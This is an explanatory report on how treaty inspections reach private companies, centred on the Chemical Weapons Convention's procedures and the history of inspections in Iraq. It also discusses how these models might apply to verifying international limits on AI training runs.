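# Verification and inspection of private companies under international agreements

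## Why is it hard to inspect a private company under a treaty?

Treaties are agreements between states, but much of what they regulate happens on private property. Companies make the chemicals, run the reactors and build the missiles that arms control agreements cover, so the evidence that a state is complying is often in a company's tanks, buildings and account books. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, has one of the most developed systems for gathering this evidence. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit civilian chemical plants around the world.

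*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK National Authority's guide for firms, outlines an inspection of a British plant that makes organic chemicals in bulk. The OPCW gives the government at least 120 hours' notice, and an official phones the company as soon as the notice arrives. Two to four inspectors land at an airport such as Manchester or Stansted with United Nations passports and equipment in sealed holdalls. British officials check that the OPCW's Director-General has signed the inspection mandate. Two civil servants and a scientist from the defence laboratory at Porton Down then escort the team to the plant. The company is asked to provide lunch, a manager briefs the inspectors, and staff show them the production units, the control room, the waste treatment works and sometimes the first-aid room. The inspectors then compare production records, invoices and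 delivery notes with what the company reported for the previous year. Before they leave, the officials check that they have erased their hard drives.

### The state in the middle

A chemical plant's owners cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, because only states can. Under *Article VI*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member state "shall grant to the inspectors access to facilities". The treaty reaches companies only through national law. *Article VII*, as published by the OPCW, requires each state to forbid "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) to do what the treaty forbids to states, and to back the ban with criminal law.

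Britain used an implementing law, which is a national law that turns a treaty duty of the state into a duty of companies. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a minister issues an authorisation for each inspection, naming the inspectors and the area they may enter. The police may use reasonable force to help the inspectors. Anyone who wilfully obstructs them commits an offence, and nobody can challenge the inspection in court until it is over.

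The OPCW has rights against the British government, the government has power over the company, and the company has the ledgers, the equipment and the staff who know what went on. All three therefore have to work together.

The OPCW cannot give a company orders, so it depends on a government that has the right law and is willing to use it. That government answers for conduct it may know little about. If a plant has lost its records or keeps a building locked, the inspectors may record an "uncertainty", which, as the UK National Authority explains, suggests to every other member that the state itself is in breach. The company then faces prosecution at home, while its government has to answer to the other members. This gives governments good reason to police their firms, but it may also give a less scrupulous government a reason to help its firms hide problems from inspectors.

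Chemical weapons verification runs smoothly in Britain. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) counts about 350 organisations that supply information each year. It lists five OPCW inspections in 2025, three at industrial sites and two at Porton Down, all of which ended without unresolved issues. But the sites cooperated and the government was willing, so their record is weak evidence about what would happen with a company that resisted inspection.

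### The working vocabulary

Verification is the process of judging whether a party keeps an agreement. The OPCW verifies Britain's compliance by studying the yearly figures from British industry and sending people to look at some of the plants they cover. An inspection is one part of verification, a visit or continuing access by outsiders who have a right to see premises, records, equipment or staff. The team's tour of the British plant was an inspection because the team had a right to be there, which a journalist touring the same plant would not have.

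Most verification starts from a declaration, a report of sites and activities that inspectors later check. A British firm that makes a listed chemical reports how many tonnes it made to Britain's national authority, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. A national authority is the government office that collects declarations, escorts inspectors and deals with the international body. Britain's is a team inside the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

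A routine inspection checks a declared site and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The OPCW selects British plants for these visits using an algorithm based on the risk a site poses and the time since its last visit. A state can request a challenge inspection when it believes another state is in breach of the treaty, and the site need not have been declared. If a government suspected that a paint factory abroad was making nerve agent, it could request an inspection there, and the host state would get as little as twelve hours' warning. Under *Article IX*, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop such a request only by a three-quarters vote, on the ground that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when the UK National Authority wrote its guide.

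Managed access means agreed limits on what inspectors see, so that they can check compliance without learning unrelated secrets. Staff might drape a sheet over a machine that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, or let the inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

Limits on inspection matter more in a company than in a missile base, because a company can do permitted and forbidden work in the same room. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws this comparison from work by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and has one use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley partly blames ordinary politics, including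 disputes over commercial confidentiality, but argues that the technology made the politics harder.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct, and they can check whether it is complete. The two jobs have little in common.

Checking that a declaration is correct is mostly bookkeeping, plus a site visit. For a chemical on the treaty's lists, inspectors calculate a mass balance. The opening stock, plus what the plant made or bought, minus what it used, sold, threw away or lost, should equal the current stock. If a plant began the year with 50 tonnes, made 300, sold 310 and lost 5 as waste, it should have 35 tonnes left. If the tank holds only 20, the plant has to explain the missing 15. The explanation may be ordinary, such as a leak or an invoice recorded in the wrong year, but the inspectors know what they are looking for and when they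 have found it.

Checking completeness means finding out whether the state left anything out, and inspectors have no list of omissions to work through. Iraq is the standard case. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, Iraq's declared nuclear facilities included research reactors at Tuwaitha, on the edge of Baghdad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the declared sites regularly. The minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the agency's reports showed no significant diversion of material, yet Iraq had got round the whole system in its pursuit of a bomb (Hansard, 1991). Part of the secret work went on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. The IAEA has since argued that inspectors with wider powers could have prevented most of it.

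Completeness is much harder to verify than correctness, partly because the area to search is so large. Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, told its governing board in December 1991 that inspectors could not wander over a whole country hoping to stumble on something. They need to know where to look, and that information tends to come from outside the agency, through satellite images, intelligence services and the press. Sometimes the first clue comes from checking whether a declaration is correct. In North Korea, the agency found that its own results did not fit the country's initial declaration. Satellite images from a member state then pointed to two undeclared sites that might explain the mismatch. North Korea would not let inspectors into the sites, and in April 1993 the board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

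The other reason is that the search has no clear end. A mass balance either closes or doesn't, but if inspectors find nothing for a year, there may be nothing there or they may have looked in the wrong places. The IAEA's results show how slowly confidence builds. After Iraq, it began to offer states an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force that year, and the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because its work on undeclared activities was still going on, so the narrower conclusion is not an accusation against them.

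The IAEA has written that nobody can deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state. When private companies are involved, they have to cooperate too. A national authority can pass on only what it knows, and it may not know about a firm that never files a report, so an honest government can sign a false declaration. When inspectors find an unlisted workshop, they have to work out whether the government lied to them or the company lied to the government, and the remedies differ a good deal.

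Chemical inspectors at an industrial plant check the declared figures and are also required to look for undeclared chemicals of the most dangerous class, those that states developed as weapons. This tests whether the declaration is complete, but only for that plant. For plants that nobody declared, the Convention relies largely on challenge inspections, which states have been very reluctant to use.

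In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found that the older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. The strengthened system has had no known major failure, although a perfectly hidden programme would not appear in the record.

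Verification always leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements rather than technical ones, as Daley points out. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required on-site inspection.

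### Four questions for any inspection system

Inspection systems for chemicals, reactors, missiles and banks look very different, but they can be compared by asking who owes the duty, who may enter, what the company may withhold, and what happens after a refusal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the duty to allow inspections on the state, which passes it on to companies through national law. A company could in principle owe a duty more directly, for example by signing a contract, and inspectors would then rely less on a government.

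A company may be inspected by a rival state's officials or by international civil servants, and the two pose different risks to its secrets. The OPCW's standing corps of international inspectors is less typical than it may seem. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties check each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. Agreements among many states use an international body in just under half of their mechanisms. Such bodies handle 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, which fits the idea that accusations need a neutral party to investigate them, although 13 is a small sample.

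A country's constitution partly determines what a company there may withhold from inspectors. For challenge inspections, Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the host state to allow the greatest degree of access possible, taking into account any constitutional rules on property, searches and seizures. A state that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to settle the compliance concern by other means, and it may not use these exceptions to hide a violation.

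Refusing an inspection can have consequences for both the state and the company. Under *Article XII*, which deals only with states, the members can suspend a state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take a grave case to the United Nations. The company answers to national law, and in Britain the penalty for obstructing an inspection is a fine. A fine may be enough to make a mid-sized chemical works comply, but it is less clear that it would work on a firm with more money than many governments.

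That doubt is one reason the subject has become pressing. Another is artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and governments and company leaders disagree about who should verify their safety. Baker notes that an international agreement on AI would have to restrict corporate as well as government activity. Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China each declare their largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Much of the work of complying would fall to laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers, which all have their own secrets. To check the size of a single run, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they connect and what traffic passes between them. The answers could also reveal how the company organises its most valuable process and which of its facilities do work for national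 security.

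## Which legal instruments can bind a company to accept inspection?

Companies are rarely parties to treaties, and governments have little reason to change that. A company that took part in treaty negotiations could bargain over the terms or refuse to sign, whereas a national law binds it without its consent. Inspectors who want to enter a company's premises therefore usually rely on a duty owed by a state, and international law requires less of states here than one might expect.

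### What a state owes for a company's conduct

A state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries, police forces, courts and local governments, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a chemical firm secretly makes a banned agent, that act alone does not put its government in breach.

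State ownership alone does not make a company's acts the state's. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not treat an effective seizure of property by Iran's national oil company as the state's act, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to order the seizure. Control is also hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that heavy American funding of the contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for all their acts, because that would have required effective control of the operations in question. By the same reasoning, a government that subsidises an AI laboratory does not become responsible for everything the laboratory does.

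A state can still break international law through its own inaction. Under the duty of due diligence, it must take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms by private people and to respond when they happen. Iran, for example, was responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran from the private individuals who seized it in 1979, and for failing to regain control of it. The seizure alone would not have made Iran responsible. Because the duty is to make a reasonable effort, a government with sensible laws and competent regulators may have met it even if one firm cheated. Due diligence also does not give foreign inspectors any right to enter a building.

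A state that has promised inspectors access cannot use its own law to justify failing to provide it. Courts count as organs of the state, so a judge who refuses inspectors entry can put the country in breach even if the government did everything it could to help them. This may be one reason the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches.

Some treaties go further and make states directly responsible for private activity. The clearest example is Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. If a private satellite operator breaks the treaty's rules, its state is responsible, without any need to prove that the state controlled the operator. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate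 state, so issuing a launch licence without further oversight would not be enough.

The Outer Space Treaty gives other states few ways to check that supervision. Under Article XII, their representatives may visit stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. They have no right to visit a rocket factory or control room on Earth. The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state to supervise a company, which matters when the company has its headquarters in one country and launches from another. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make governments responsible for their laboratories, but inspectors would still need a separate right of entry.

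### Four routes that depend on consent

Governments can bind a company to accept inspection in five main ways. Four depend on somebody's consent: a treaty backed by national law, supranational law, a contract, and a condition for entering a market. The fifth is a decision of the UN Security Council, which can be made without the consent of the state it targets.

Companies are usually bound by a treaty backed by an implementing law, and this works well for chemical inspections in Britain. The main weakness is that every member has to pass its own law. In a note for its March 2026 council meeting, the OPCW (2026) reported that 131 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had reported laws covering all of the treaty's basic requirements. Another 36 had reported laws covering only some of them, and 26 had reported no law or sent no information. The Marshall Islands adopted its law only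 in September 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. Until a country has such a law, its government may be obliged to give inspectors access but lack clear legal power to make a company comply.

This route also covers only the treaty's subject. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) notes that the OPCW has deep knowledge of chemical weapons but cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its AI model evaluations for review. To require this, member states would have to agree to a new duty and then pass laws to carry it out.

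Supranational law binds companies directly, without each country having to write its own statute. States give a common institution the power to make or apply the rules, as European countries did for civil nuclear material through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. A company's duty therefore applies even if a national parliament is slow to legislate. But governments must first give up a good deal of power, and few outside Europe have done so. They can also take that power back, as Britain did when it left Euratom in 2020.

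A contract binds a company because the company signed it. Firms that want to explore for minerals on the international seabed, for example, sign contracts with the International Seabed Authority, which could set terms because it controls access to the minerals. An international body with nothing to offer has less leverage, because companies that can build their products without its permission can decline the contract, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to decline.

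A market condition also ties inspection to something the company wants. A state can require foreign firms to accept inspection before they sell there, buy advanced chips or raise money. The United States does this with the auditors of foreign companies listed on its stock exchanges. The state needs no treaty, though it may need the cooperation of the firm's home state if the records are there. A state with a small market has less leverage, because firms can more easily give up that market. The firm's home state may also forbid it to comply.

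### What the Security Council can impose

Every UN member agrees in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace, allows the Council to impose duties on a state that never accepted them. Such a decision requires nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

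The UN Security Council used this power in *Resolution 1540* (2004) to set rules for every country. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, move or use these weapons, or to finance anyone who does. They must also control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks, export controls and penalties for breaking the export rules.

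Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This covers a smuggling ring but probably not a licensed manufacturer doing what its licence allows. The resolution affects legitimate companies mainly through the controls on materials, which may require a company to fill in an export form or open its storeroom to its own country's regulator.

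Under Resolution 1540, states report on their laws to a committee of Security Council members, and no international inspector comes to check. The Council asked for the first reports within six months. The resolution does not change the powers of the OPCW or the IAEA. It can therefore fill gaps in national law, including some that the OPCW counted, without giving anyone a new right to enter a plant.

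The Security Council's five permanent members settled much of the text of Resolution 1540 among themselves. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an American draft circulated among the five for months before they opened the debate to the elected members. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how the text developed from a counter-proliferation initiative into a more focused code of conduct that all five could accept.

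Thirteen years earlier, the Council had gone much further with Iraq. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and its nuclear material and facilities. A new Special Commission would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. Both could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others the commission designated. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 715* (1991), adopted that October, confirmed that the commission would go on choosing additional sites.

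The inspection terms for Iraq were more one-sided than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The commission did not need another state to request a visit, and no committee could vote to stop one. Iraq also had strong reasons to accept these terms, and did so within three days. Under Resolution 687, the formal ceasefire depended on its acceptance, and other countries could not resume buying most of its exports until the Security Council agreed that it had disarmed.

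Getting through the gates was another matter. A United Nations chronology lists one confrontation after another:

- In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment.
- That September they kept a team in a car park for four days because it would not give up documents about the nuclear programme. They let the team leave after the Council's president threatened enforcement action.
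- In July 1992 Iraq refused to let inspectors into its Ministry of Agriculture for more than three weeks. What they found afterwards was consistent with somebody having removed items in the meantime.
- In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside a site filmed people burning documents and dumping ash in a river.

The inspectors still achieved a lot. The same United Nations chronology records the destruction of Iraq's main biological weapons plant and large quantities of chemical agents. But a 1999 report published by the United Nations concludes that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the commission for its first four years. The deception became clear after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan in August 1995 and Iraq handed over a large cache of documents. In 1998 Iraq halted the disarmament work and then the monitoring. The Council condemned both decisions,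 according to the list of resolutions from UNSCOM, the Special Commission. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, identified shaky political support as the commission's weakness. The inspectors' legal right of entry was about as strong as international law can provide, but its usefulness depended on the Council's willingness to back it.

From 1996 the inspectors monitored imports that could help Iraq to rearm, which brought private companies into the system. According to *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, an account that takes Iraq's side, the inspectors' visits covered private trading offices, small plants and food companies. Even the Security Council had to rely on national law to reach suppliers outside Iraq. The United Nations plan for the system left each government to decide how to make its exporters report their sales, for example by requiring licences.

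The veto limits this route further. Resolution 687 passed by twelve votes to one, with Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Cuba's vote against it could not block the resolution, but a vote against by any permanent member would have. The veto could also prolong Iraq's export ban, because the Council had to agree before the ban could end. One permanent member could therefore keep it in place after the others had lost interest.

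The veto limits the Security Council's usefulness for inspecting AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and both are permanent members of the Council. The Council could send inspectors into an American or Chinese company only if that company's government allowed the vote to pass, and a government willing to do that could pass a domestic law instead. The Council would be more useful if the two countries had already agreed on limits and wanted to impose them on a third.

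The table sets the five routes against the questions about duty, entry, secrecy and refusal.

| Route | Who owes the duty? | Who may enter? | What may the company withhold? | What happens after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty plus implementing law | The state under the treaty; the company under national law | International or foreign inspectors, usually with local officials | Whatever managed access and the national constitution protect | The company faces national penalties; the state answers to other members |
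| Supranational law | The company | The supranational body's inspectors | Whatever that law exempts | The body can punish the company, but may need national police to force entry |
| Contract with an international body | The company that signed | Inspectors from the body | Whatever the contract exempts | The company can lose the contract and the benefits that came with it |
| Condition for entering a market | The company, if it wants access | The market state's regulator, with the home state's permission for visits there | Whatever the regulator agrees to leave out; home law may forbid disclosure | The company can lose access to the market |
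| Security Council decision | The state | Inspectors whom the Council authorises | Very little, if the Council copies the terms it gave Iraq | The state may face sanctions or force, if no permanent member objects |

### One company in three countries

A large company is usually a group of separate legal persons, and no single government has power over all of them. Suppose an AI developer's parent company is in state A, a subsidiary runs a data centre in state B, and a customer in state C rents the chips there over the internet. All three states have joined an agreement with the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

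The customer rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is 2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is twice the limit if the customer spends the whole month training a model, but the customer does nothing wrong if it spends the month answering users' questions with an existing model.

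State B has the strongest power over the building. It can order the subsidiary to let inspectors in to count the chips, read the electricity meters and copy any logs on the site. These checks would show how much computing the customer could have done, and perhaps how much it did. But the customer may have encrypted its data, and B's officials cannot cross into A or C to collect the keys.

State A can open the headquarters to inspectors and order the parent to produce its records, which may include records held abroad because the parent controls the subsidiary. Similarly, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud providers under American jurisdiction to answer valid legal demands for data they control, wherever they store it. A can also order the parent to instruct its subsidiary to cooperate. It cannot send its own officials into the data centre without B's permission, because a state may make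 rules for its companies' conduct abroad but may not enforce them on another state's territory. If B's secrecy laws forbid the subsidiary to send records to A, the group may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

State C can order the customer to explain what it was doing and hand over its code, training logs and invoices. That is probably the quickest way to learn whether the chips were training a model. C has no power to enter the data centre, but it could bar the group from selling its services in C unless the group accepts inspection of the data centre.

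To get a reliable answer, an inspector would therefore want the chip count from B, the account records from A and the code from C. Without all three, the inspector could miss a customer that trains a model for ten days in B, then moves it unfinished to two other providers in other countries for ten days each. Each data centre would supply about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is below the ban's threshold. Inspectors at any one site could see an apparently legal run, and the total might exist only in the customer's files in C. An agreement therefore has to oblige members to share what they find, as well as to admit inspectors.

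### States that stay out or leave

If A never joins, it has no obligations under the agreement, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. B can still open the data centre to inspectors, and C can still question the customer. But inspectors lose access to the parent's headquarters, records and researchers, and to any data centres in A. A could also order the parent not to answer foreign inspectors.

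B and C would then have to use their leverage over the group's business. B could make inspection a condition for operating a data centre, and C could bar the group's services. The group might comply, or it might move its computing to A. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China put pressure on states that stay outside, through economic sanctions and export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they show why a non-member matters more if it has a strong AI industry.

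A state can leave a treaty it has joined. Members of the Outer Space Treaty must give a year's notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During the notice period, A would still owe access, and the other members could negotiate or prepare sanctions. Once it ended, A's implementing law might remain in force until parliament repealed it, but inspectors would no longer have a treaty right to enter. They would keep the records they had already collected, but these would soon be out of date. The training run in the example took only 30 days, so a company with its chips and data ready could finish a banned run within a month of A's departure. A government may also stop cooperating with inspectors without formally withdrawing, as Iraq did in 1998.

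Treaty drafters can make an agreement less dependent on a company's home state by giving duties to several states. Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used can all be liable for damage the object causes. An AI agreement could similarly make one state answerable for every data centre on its soil, whoever owns it, and another answerable for its customers who rent chips abroad. The agreement would still depend on the home state if a company kept its headquarters, chips and customers there.

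## How does an international inspection of a chemical company work?

In the chemical industry, more widely than in any other, governments have used a treaty backed by national law to give international inspectors access to ordinary private companies. Most of the work is clerical, and it begins months before an inspector travels.

Suppose a plant in the north of England makes 900 tonnes a year of triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant for plastics. The product is useless as a weapon, but it contains phosphorus, as nerve agents do, and the plant makes it from phosphorus oxychloride, which is also used to make some nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore covers the plant, and the company must report its output every year, even if inspectors never come.

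### Which plants inspectors may visit

The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses that could also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. For example, manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

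A plant that makes none of these may still be open to inspection if it makes enough discrete organic chemicals, a category that includes nearly every carbon compound except carbon's oxides and sulphides and the metal carbonates. These plants are a concern because reactors and pipework built for flame retardants or pesticides may also be able to make a nerve agent. The OPCW calls them "other chemical production facilities", and the flame-retardant plant is one of them.

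The limits below come from the UK National Authority's guide for companies.

| Type of site | When inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production | 24 hours before the team lands | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes in a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours |
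| Schedule 3 | Production of more than 200 tonnes in a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facility | Production of more than 200 tonnes of discrete organic chemicals in a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |

The 10-kilogram limit applies to BZ, a hallucinogenic agent that the United States once stockpiled. A plant can be inspected under Schedule 2 if it made, processed or consumed more of a chemical than the limit allows in any one of the past three years.

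A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine must declare it, but inspectors have no right to make routine visits until output passes 200 tonnes. The flame-retardant plant makes 900 tonnes, well over both limits.

The national authority has to send the company's figures to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. Britain filed its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 69 states with something to declare for 2024 met the deadline and 21 missed it. Kuwait's figures arrived on 30 March 2026, a year late.

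By the end of that month, 101 of the treaty's 193 members had filed declarations for 2024, and 11 of these had reported no relevant activity. Most of the other 92 probably have little chemical industry, but officials in The Hague can't easily tell a country with nothing to declare from one that never asked its companies.

### Inside the plant

When the OPCW's selection system picks a plant that makes flame retardants, the company has five days to get ready. The inspectors bring a mandate to check that the declared figures are right, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to weapons. Once they land, the host country must get them to the plant within twelve hours.

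Inspectors arrive knowing very little about the site. The company has to declare how much it makes but not how, so they depend on a briefing from the managers, which may last up to three hours. The briefing saves time, but it also means that the inspectors' first account of the site comes from the company. They can check that account on the tour by asking staff to unlock buildings, show them disused equipment or take an inventory while they watch, but they may not operate anything themselves.

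Inspectors also look for things that have little to do with the declared product. The UK National Authority tells companies to expect questions about air filtration, detectors, first-aid training and the medicines on site. A workshop making nerve agent would need unusually good ventilation and probably a supply of antidotes such as atropine. Neither would prove anything alone, since pesticide makers may keep atropine too, but it would be odd to find both where a company makes flame retardant.

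The records check at the flame-retardant plant is narrower than at a Schedule 2 site, where inspectors work out a mass balance from three years of records. At the plant, they look only at the previous year and the current year to date, and they have to confirm only the total output of declared chemicals. They don't have to account for every drum of phosphorus oxychloride the plant bought, although they might ask about a large gap.

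Inspectors can also take samples, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. For sampling, the team usually adds two inspectors and needs about 20 square metres of laboratory space. The plant's own staff draw the samples while the inspectors and escorts watch. The usual instrument separates each sample into its components and compares them with a library of known chemicals. The OPCW can run the software in a "blinded" mode, which reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty. This lets inspectors check a reactor for traces of sarin, for example, without learning the recipe for the flame retardant made in it.

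Samples normally stay on the site. If nobody can analyse them there or elsewhere in the country, the British authorities may agree to send them to a laboratory that the OPCW has approved. American law does not allow samples to leave the United States.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team writes a preliminary report. Company managers read the draft, correct mistakes and point out commercial secrets, and they agree how confidential it should be. The OPCW and the British government each sign and keep a copy, and the company also gets one. Back in The Hague, the team leader goes over the findings with supervisors, and a final report usually follows within two weeks. It can differ from the preliminary one, but the UK National Authority says major issues will already have come up at the plant.

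### Protecting the company's secrets

British officials visit newly declared Schedule 2 plants in advance to explain the rules. They stay with the inspectors throughout the inspection, answer questions and advise the company on managed access. They have to give the inspectors everything the treaty entitles them to and stop them from going beyond it. These duties are compatible enough in Britain, but the escorts work for the government whose compliance is being checked. In a country with something to hide, officials in the same role could steer inspectors away from it.

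Managed access can be as simple as logging off computers, clearing papers from a desk or letting only one inspector into a sensitive room. The UK National Authority advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because a plant that covers everything up looks suspicious and will face more questions. A company that uses them still has to show that it is complying with the treaty.

At the more sensitive sites, a facility agreement settles many of these matters in advance. It is a written arrangement between the state and the OPCW that sets out how inspectors will examine one site, including which areas and records they will see, where they may take samples and how they will store documents. Schedule 1 facilities need one, and so do Schedule 2 sites unless the government and the OPCW agree to do without it. The OPCW would draw one up for the flame-retardant plant only if the British government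 asked. An agreement prevents arguments when the inspectors arrive, but the company also learns from it, in some detail, what they will examine.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs what happens to the information afterwards. The OPCW may collect only what it needs to judge compliance, and only employees who need a document for their work may see it. Sensitive material is classified as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If somebody leaks a secret, the Director-General must investigate and can lift that person's immunity from prosecution. A separate commission deals with disputes between a member state and the OPCW.

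The annex is weaker on compensation, because it exempts the OPCW from liability when its staff break confidentiality. If an inspector leaked a company's process to a competitor, the inspector might be prosecuted, but the treaty would give the company no claim against the OPCW for its losses. Britain also makes it a crime to disclose, without permission, information obtained under its chemical weapons law, which helps deter leaks but doesn't compensate anyone for them.

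Inspection reports stay confidential, so outsiders see little more than the annual totals and have to take the quality of the inspections largely on trust.

### Why the chemical industry helped

These protections owe much to the chemical industry, which helped design the system during the 1980s and early 1990s. Companies opened plants for trial inspections, which let officials find out what a visit would disrupt and which secrets it might expose. In September 1989, industry representatives met officials from more than sixty governments in Canberra and backed a complete ban on chemical weapons. The British government also consulted its chemical industry intensively before the treaty took effect.

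The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. Iraq had used poison gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, and Western firms had supplied some of the chemicals and equipment. A West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and the company's head went to prison. A public system of declarations and inspections let other companies show that their business was legitimate.

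Trade mattered at least as much, because governments were already tightening export controls on chemicals and a common treaty promised more uniform rules. The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them from April 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade body, warned that its members could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect.

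The industry also gave up very little. Chemical weapons were a tiny part of its business, inspections were short and infrequent, and companies had helped write the confidentiality rules. Their support is good evidence that firms will accept inspectors when the terms suit them, but much weaker evidence that an industry will do so when its main product is what governments want to restrict.

### How likely is a visit?

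In 2025 the OPCW inspected three of the 66 British organisations that declared production of discrete organic chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. If every site had the same chance each year, the probability of at least one visit in *n* years would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance in a single year. Here *p* is 3/66, or about 4.5%. The chance of escaping for ten years is 0.955 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of at least one visit. In 2024 the OPCW inspected six of 69. At that rate the chance over ten years is about 60%.

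A single year's figures can be misleading, because the pandemic sharply reduced the number of visits. Inspectors came to Britain only once in 2022. Based on the actual numbers for each year, a site that declared every year from 2016 to 2025 would have had about a 41% chance of at least one visit if every declared site had been equally likely to be selected each year.

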